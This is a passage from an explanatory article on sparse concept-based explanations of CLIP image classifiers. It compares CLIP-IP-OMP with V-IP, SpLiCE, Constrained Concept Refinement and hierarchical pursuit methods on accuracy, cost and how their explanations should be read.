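CLIP-IP-OMP was ahead on every data set for the first few concepts. The researchers attribute this to the fact that IP-OMP uses the image to choose its first concept, while V-IP has to start with the same query for every image. V-IP's first answer is therefore a single number about a fixed concept. With CLIP-IP-OMP, the linear layer also receives the identity of the concept, out of 4,523, that best fitted the image, and that choice depends on the whole image. Some of the early lead comes from this extra information, so the lead does not show that IP-OMP's concepts are better questions.

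Ignoring the label should hurt most on CUB-200, because all the pictures show birds and the concepts that help to rebuild the image vector may describe what most birds have in common. With ten concepts, the classifier mistook a yellow-breasted chat for a chestnut-sided warbler, and the researchers conjecture that it needed more concepts to tell them apart. The dictionary was adequate, since using all 208 concepts gives about 75% accuracy. V-IP does better with the same dictionary and CLIP vectors, which is consistent with the selection being at fault, although V-IP also has a more flexible classifier.

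### Computing costs

Chattopadhyay and colleagues presented CLIP-IP-OMP as the faster method, and measured running times on ImageNet with a single NVIDIA RTX A5000 graphics processor. Coding all 1.28 million training images took about 40 hours with 50 concepts per image and about 6 hours with 10. Training the label-free model took about 50 hours for one choice of settings, and training V-IP took about 4 days.

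The coding times exclude training the linear layer, which must be done separately for each explanation length. On ImageNet, training took 1,000 passes through the training codes at about 17 seconds each, or nearly 5 hours. This brings the ImageNet total to about 11 hours with 10 concepts and 45 hours with 50. On Places365, which has 1.8 million images, each pass took about 50 seconds, for a total training time of 14 hours. IP-OMP needs no training, and a run of 50 rounds also produces all the shorter codes, so trying a shorter length only requires training another linear layer.

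CLIP-IP-OMP clearly saves time over V-IP, but its saving over the label-free model is less certain. Oikarinen and colleagues reported that a full training run of the label-free model took at most 20 hours, even for their largest data sets and on an older processor, the Tesla P100. Most of that time went into computing network outputs that they could save and reuse, after which training took less than 4 hours. Liang and colleagues later timed the coding step of CLIP-IP-OMP at about 33 hours for 50 concepts on a Tesla V100, which agrees reasonably well with the original figure. They also proposed a successor that takes about 2 hours.

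### What an explanation shows

As with Vidal's earlier models, the explanation is guaranteed to be faithful only for the last step, which here goes from the code to the label. The code comes from CLIP, whose scores reflect how strongly a concept is associated with the image as well as whether it is present.

A code can include concepts that don't describe the image, most clearly in the examples that Chattopadhyay and colleagues chose to show. A tiger's code gave a positive weight to "a Savannah", though the photograph shows no savannah. "Prey animal" also helped to identify the tiger, which is a predator. The acoustic guitar's code included "a guitar case", though none is visible. For a hockey arena, the positive concepts were "pucks", "pads", "a Zamboni" (a machine that resurfaces ice), "state" and "a scorpion". The researchers suggest that "a scorpion" comes from hockey teams with that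 name, such as the Hanover Scorpions, but they have no explanation for "state". These concepts accurately show what the linear layer received, but they would mislead a reader who took them as descriptions of the picture.

Concept errors are worse on small, blurry images. On CIFAR-100, where the originals measure 32 by 32 pixels, a forest image was assigned the concept "two large, compound eyes" and a rose "baby possums". The linear layer often learned to discount such errors. It gave "quadruped" almost no weight in recognising a truck, and gave the compound eyes a negative weight in recognising the forest. But it misclassified a cockroach on a blue background as a trout, with "aquatic animal" prominent in the image's code.

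The code weights can also be misread. Chattopadhyay and colleagues treat a large positive weight as a sign that the concept fits the image, because CLIP's training gives matching pairs a high dot product. But least squares sets all the weights together, so a concept's weight can differ from its dot product with the image. If an image has dot products of 0.25 and 0.15 with two concepts whose dot product with each other is 0.8, the weights are about 0.36 and −0.14. The second concept then counts as absent even though its dot product with the image is positive. "A striped coat" may have a negative weight in the snow leopard's code partly because "spotted or striped fur" is also there. Later researchers objected to negative weights on other grounds.

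The evidence that people find these explanations helpful is limited to about two dozen selected images with the researchers' comments. Oikarinen and colleagues tested the label-free model by showing paid raters pairs of explanations for 350 ImageNet images. About 64% of the responses favoured their model over an ordinary network with automatically labelled units. That result can't be applied to CLIP-IP-OMP, partly because the raters saw only concepts with positive scores and positive weights.

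Chattopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only for images, because it relies on CLIP, and that it needs a separate classifier, because IP-OMP ignores the class label. Ignoring the label also lets in irrelevant concepts. Chan and colleagues point out that V-IP would never select the question of whether a car is red when classifying birds, because the answer would always be no and couldn't help distinguish species. IP-OMP has no such safeguard, and the tiger's nine concepts included "witch" and "salty flavor", both with negative weights.

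## What later researchers adopted, criticised and improved

NeurIPS selected the 2023 paper by Chattopadhyay and colleagues as a spotlight, a distinction given to about 3% of submissions. Much of the later work concerns its classifier rather than its theorem. Other researchers kept the idea of describing a CLIP vector with a few words but disagreed about which words to allow, whether a word may have a negative weight, and how far to trust CLIP's vectors for the words.

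### SpLiCE and its general vocabulary

The method most similar to CLIP-IP-OMP came from Harvard. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) also rebuild an image's CLIP vector from the text vectors of a few concepts. They wanted to explain CLIP itself, whatever it is used for, and objected that the 2023 method needs a new dictionary for each task and that its codes include negative concepts.

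SpLiCE uses one vocabulary for everything, made up of the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400M, a collection of captioned images on which many versions of CLIP were trained. Bhalla and colleagues removed pornographic and similar material, near-duplicates, and phrases whose vectors were close to the average of their two words. SpLiCE doesn't use a language model to generate concepts, so its vocabulary does not depend on which features GPT-3 lists as typical of a snow leopard.

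CLIP's image vectors lie in one narrow cone and its text vectors in another. The average cosine similarity is about 0.3 between two images or two texts, but close to zero between an image and a text. Because SpLiCE restricts the weights to positive values, its combinations of text vectors stay in the text cone and can't get near an image vector. SpLiCE therefore subtracts the average image vector from every image vector and the average concept vector from every concept vector, then scales the results to length one. After this centring, all the average cosine similarities are about zero.

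If $z$ is the centred image vector and the columns of $C$ are the centred concepts, SpLiCE finds the weights $w$ by solving

$$\min_{w \ge 0}\; \|Cw - z\|^2 + 2\lambda \|w\|_1.$$

Here $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the weights, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer of them nonzero. This standard method, called the lasso, sets all the weights together instead of choosing atoms one at a time, so the user controls the explanation length only indirectly. Most experiments used settings that gave 5 to 20 concepts per image.

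Both methods assume that CLIP vectors add up roughly as concepts do. Bhalla and colleagues tested this by placing two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image and measuring how well a weighted sum of the separate pictures' vectors could reproduce the vector of the combined image. The best weights were between 0.42 and 0.48, close to a plain average, but the cosine between the weighted sum and the combined image's vector was only about 0.75. That leaves more than two fifths of the squared length unexplained, even with just two pictures and no words.

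### Good labels from a poor reconstruction

CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing the image's vector with the vectors of phrases such as "A photo of a dog". To see what a SpLiCE code preserves, Bhalla and colleagues turned each code back into a vector and classified that vector instead of the original. With 20 to 35 concepts, accuracy fell from 90% to 86% on the Caltech101 collection of objects and from 67% to 66% on SUN397, a collection of scenes. It stayed at 96% on STL10 but dropped from 92% to 83% on VOC2007.

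The rebuilt vectors were still far from the originals. The 15,000 real words and phrases often achieved no better cosine similarity than 15,000 random vectors, although they were much better for classification. Bhalla and colleagues think the gap arises because CLIP also encodes non-conceptual information, such as lighting and camera position, which a dictionary of words leaves out. That is plausible, but some of the missing content is surely conceptual. Many ImageNet classes are animals that are hard to describe in one or two words, such as the red-breasted merganser, and adding the class names to the vocabulary raised accuracy considerably.

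The result complicates the information-theoretic reading of IP-OMP. In the Gaussian game of the 2023 theorem, the information gained from an atom depends only on how much it reduces the reconstruction error. By that measure, a set of random vectors can be about as informative as a set of words, even though the random vectors mean nothing to a reader and are much less useful for naming the object.

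A general vocabulary also lacks the filter that excluded class names from the 2023 dictionaries. SpLiCE describes ImageNet's curly-coated retrievers with "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog", which is accurate but comes close to naming the class.

That is less of a problem if the aim is to inspect a data set. When Bhalla and colleagues averaged the codes of the class "woman" in CIFAR-100, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts. They checked the pictures and found that at least 70 of the 600 showed women in bikinis, underwear or partial undress. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) accordingly classes SpLiCE as a way to interpret CLIP rather than as a classifier, though Bhalla and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on its codes.

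### The dispute over negative concepts

Chattopadhyay and colleagues read a negative weight as evidence that something is absent. In the code for a picture of a great white shark, "swan", "planets", "streetcar" and "a toad" had negative weights, and the researchers argue that the presence of any of these would show that the picture was of something else. They make the same argument about "trash", "gym clothes" and "spider" for a goldfish.

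Bhalla and colleagues reply that the negative of a concept usually has no meaning, because concepts like "tiger" have no opposite. Even when a concept does have one, as "day" does, they found that the opposite's CLIP vector is not the negative of the concept's vector. They therefore put both words in the vocabulary and allow no negative weights.

They also tested SpLiCE with negative weights allowed. The reconstruction improved slightly, but the concepts matched human captions less well. This second finding is weaker than it looks because captions describe what is in a picture, so a correct statement that the shark picture contains no streetcar would count as a mismatch.

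Their user study compares the methods more directly. Participants saw 20 randomly chosen, correctly classified ImageNet images, each with the six most important concepts from each of two methods, and rated the explanations from 1 to 5. They rated SpLiCE's explanations significantly more relevant to the image and more informative than those of either IP-OMP or the label-free concept bottleneck model. But the methods differed in vocabulary and centring as well as in the sign of the weights, so the study can't show that negative concepts caused the lower ratings.

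Another reason to distrust the odder negative concepts is that all text vectors share a component, which puts them in the same cone. Adding concepts with positive weights builds up this component, which the image vector lacks, and subtracting other concepts cancels it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues do not describe centring the vectors, which would remove the shared component. Some of their negative concepts may therefore be there mainly to cancel it, a purpose "streetcar" would serve as well as "planets".

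The objection still goes too far if it rules out every negative concept. Knowing that a big cat has no stripes is useful because a reader might have expected them. A reader learns little from the absence of a streetcar in a picture of a shark, since nobody expects one there and thousands of other things are missing too. Negative weights are part of the calculation in CLIP-IP-OMP, but their usefulness to a reader trying to understand the picture depends on the concept.

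### Adjusting the concept vectors

SpLiCE centres CLIP's concept vectors but otherwise uses them unchanged. CLIP learned from internet captions, many of them vague or wrong, so its vector for a concept may point slightly in the wrong direction. Constrained Concept Refinement, a method by Liang and colleagues, corrects the vectors during training.

To say what a wrong vector is, they reinterpret the Gaussian construction. In the 2023 proof, the answer to a query is by definition the projection of its atom, so an atom can't be inaccurate. Liang and colleagues instead assume that query $i$ has a true vector $v_i$, which the algorithm may not know, and that nature produces the answers and the target as

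$$q_i = \langle v_i, Z\rangle, \qquad y = \langle x, Z\rangle.$$

The algorithm works with an estimate $d_i$ of each $v_i$, and the 2023 result is the special case in which every estimate is exact. This setup makes a theory of errors possible, but it turns a proof device into a modelling assumption that the original theorem doesn't need. It is also hard to see how the class of a photograph could be a Gaussian projection of its CLIP vector.

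Their Theorem 2 considers a signal made from exactly $k$ of the true vectors, which are perpendicular to one another and have length one. The weights lie between $\gamma$ and $\Gamma$ in absolute value. With exact vectors, IP-OMP predicts the target perfectly. For any small enough $\varepsilon$, however, there is another dictionary, with no atom off by more than $\varepsilon$, for which the expected squared error is at least

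$$\frac{81\,(k-1)\,\varepsilon^2\gamma^2}{200}.$$

The proof pairs the true vectors and rotates each pair by a small angle within its plane. IP-OMP still selects the right queries, but it weights their answers slightly incorrectly.

Liang and colleagues say the loss is proportional to the error in the vectors. This is true of the typical size of the prediction error, but the squared error grows with $\varepsilon^2$. The loss in their example is modest. When $k$ is even, the squared error is exactly $\varepsilon^2$ times the squared length of the signal, or 1% of it if the atoms are off by 0.1. The theorem therefore shows that inaccurate vectors can do harm, but not that they do much. Its setting, with perpendicular vectors, is also far from real dictionaries. The ImageNet dictionary has 4,523 concepts, but a space of 512 dimensions has room for at most 512 perpendicular vectors.

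They also complain that the link between IP-OMP and OMP "lacks rigor" because of the extra normalisation, which makes it hard to apply the known guarantees for OMP. This seems unfair, because the 2023 theorem is exact about the normalised rule, and Soussen and colleagues had already proved that Tropp's recovery condition covers it.

### Accuracy after the adjustment

The practical algorithm differs from IP-OMP more than its theory suggests. It first makes the concept vectors more nearly perpendicular. It then computes the dot product of the image with every concept and keeps those whose absolute value exceeds a threshold. Unlike IP-OMP, it has no rounds, residual or refitting. A linear layer predicts the class from the remaining dot products, and training adjusts the layer and the concept vectors together. After each training step, the algorithm moves any concept vector that is more than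 a fixed distance from its starting point back within that distance.

The new method is much faster than CLIP-IP-OMP, in large part because it drops the rounds. Selection still uses only dot products, but the vectors are trained on labelled images, so the dot products reflect the class label, which IP-OMP ignores.

With the maximum distance set at 0.1, the method was more accurate than both CLIP-IP-OMP and the label-free model on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and Places365, but not on CUB-200. A control version that kept the concept vectors fixed did worse than the full method, so adjusting them contributed to the gain. The explanations averaged 11 concepts on CIFAR-10, 20 on CIFAR-100, 44 on Places365 and 49 on ImageNet, so they were not especially short.

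### What a concept means once its vector has moved

The adjusted vectors keep their original labels, so the reader has to trust that the vector labelled "a flag" still means that after training has moved it to improve the predictions.

The change is small when measured by angle. A unit vector that moves by 0.1 turns by less than 6 degrees and keeps a cosine similarity of 0.995 with its old position. The filters for the 2023 dictionaries treated two concepts as duplicates only when their similarity exceeded 0.9, so an adjusted vector should stay much closer to its own word than to any other in the list.

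But the classifier's inputs are dot products with images, and moving a concept's vector by 0.1 can change one of these by as much as 0.1. That is a large change when the average dot product between an image and a text is close to zero, and it could be enough to add a concept to an explanation or remove it. On ImageNet the average move was 0.097, so nearly all the vectors must have ended up at or near the limit, and training would probably have moved them further without it. These distances also leave out the earlier step that pushed the concepts apart, because Liang and colleagues measure from the positions after it.

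Their theory offers some reassurance, but only under its assumptions. The adjusted vectors move steadily towards the true ones if the true vectors are perpendicular and span the whole space, the starting errors are small, and there are enough training examples. In that case, accuracy and interpretability improve together, because the theory defines interpretability as closeness to the true vectors. But with CLIP, nobody knows where the true vector for "a flag" is, or whether one exists, and training rewards only correct labels.

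Liang and colleagues also show examples from Places365. In one, the model recognises a golf course mainly by "designated fairways and greens" and gives little weight to "a flag". That is sensible, but a few good examples can't rule out that other vectors have come to encode information about the class that their names don't describe. A better test would check whether each adjusted vector still identifies images that people have labelled with its concept.

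### The later work of Vidal's group

Vidal's group also began to learn its queries from data. Kolek and colleagues represented queries as vectors in CLIP's space and adjusted them during training, much as Liang and colleagues did, but they selected the queries with V-IP, so the target was still the class label. For language models, Chan, Ge and colleagues kept IP's criterion but changed how they estimated uncertainty. They replaced the model's badly calibrated probabilities with the average size of conformal prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers calibrated to contain the right one with a chosen frequency. They therefore favoured questions that were expected to leave a short list.

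Neither project uses IP-OMP, which would not have suited the second anyway, because it has to know the target's vector in advance.

*Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, by Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, continues the work that began with CLIP-IP-OMP. They cite the 2023 paper for the idea that each round of OMP selects the concept that best explains what is still unexplained. But they use ordinary OMP as their baseline and then modify it, so the group kept the interpretation but dropped the one term that distinguishes IP-OMP.

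Some later researchers criticise sparse coding for treating concepts as an unordered list, so that it may describe a cat as both an animal and a vehicle, although no object is both. They arrange the concepts in a tree, for example from animal to mammal to cat, and require each explanation to follow a single path down from the top.

Each atom also becomes the difference between a category's vector and its parent's, so the atom for a polar bear represents what distinguishes it from bears in general, perhaps its white fur. The category vectors are averages of CLIP image vectors, not text vectors, which avoids the gap between the two. At each level, the algorithm searches only the children of the categories it has reached. It keeps several candidate paths so that it can recover from a mistake near the top.

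In theory, restricting the search to the right branch can make it easier to guarantee that OMP succeeds. Tropp's condition for success must hold for every atom outside the true set, and the branch contains fewer such atoms, so the condition can hold there even when it fails for the whole dictionary.

On CIFAR-100, ImageNet and ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, the method recovered the correct concepts more reliably than OMP or a concept bottleneck model. Its classification accuracy was similar with plenty of training data, and higher on ImageNet with only a few images per class. However, the comparison of concepts favours the new method by design, because the correct answer is always a path through the tree and OMP is free to leave that path. The explanation also ends at the class itself, which the 2023 filters would have excluded. The researchers acknowledge that a poor tree leads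 to poor explanations.

### Matching pursuit for reading neural networks

Other researchers have come to matching pursuit through sparse autoencoders, networks trained to reconstruct another network's internal activity from a few learned directions. An ordinary sparse autoencoder selects all its directions at once. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) designed one that selects them one at a time, each to fit what the earlier ones left over. They started from matching pursuit as developed in signal processing, not from information pursuit. Training doesn't name the directions, so someone has to work out afterwards what each one represents.

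*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) returns to named concepts and applies them to CLIP's weights instead of its image vectors. Its algorithm, Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit, extends an older version of OMP that, like SpLiCE, allows only positive weights. It also gives each candidate a bonus for resembling the concepts already chosen. Ordinary OMP puts such candidates at a disadvantage. IP-OMP removes that disadvantage, whereas the bonus favours these candidates. The algorithm can therefore select a concept that reduces the error less but makes the list more coherent and easier to read.
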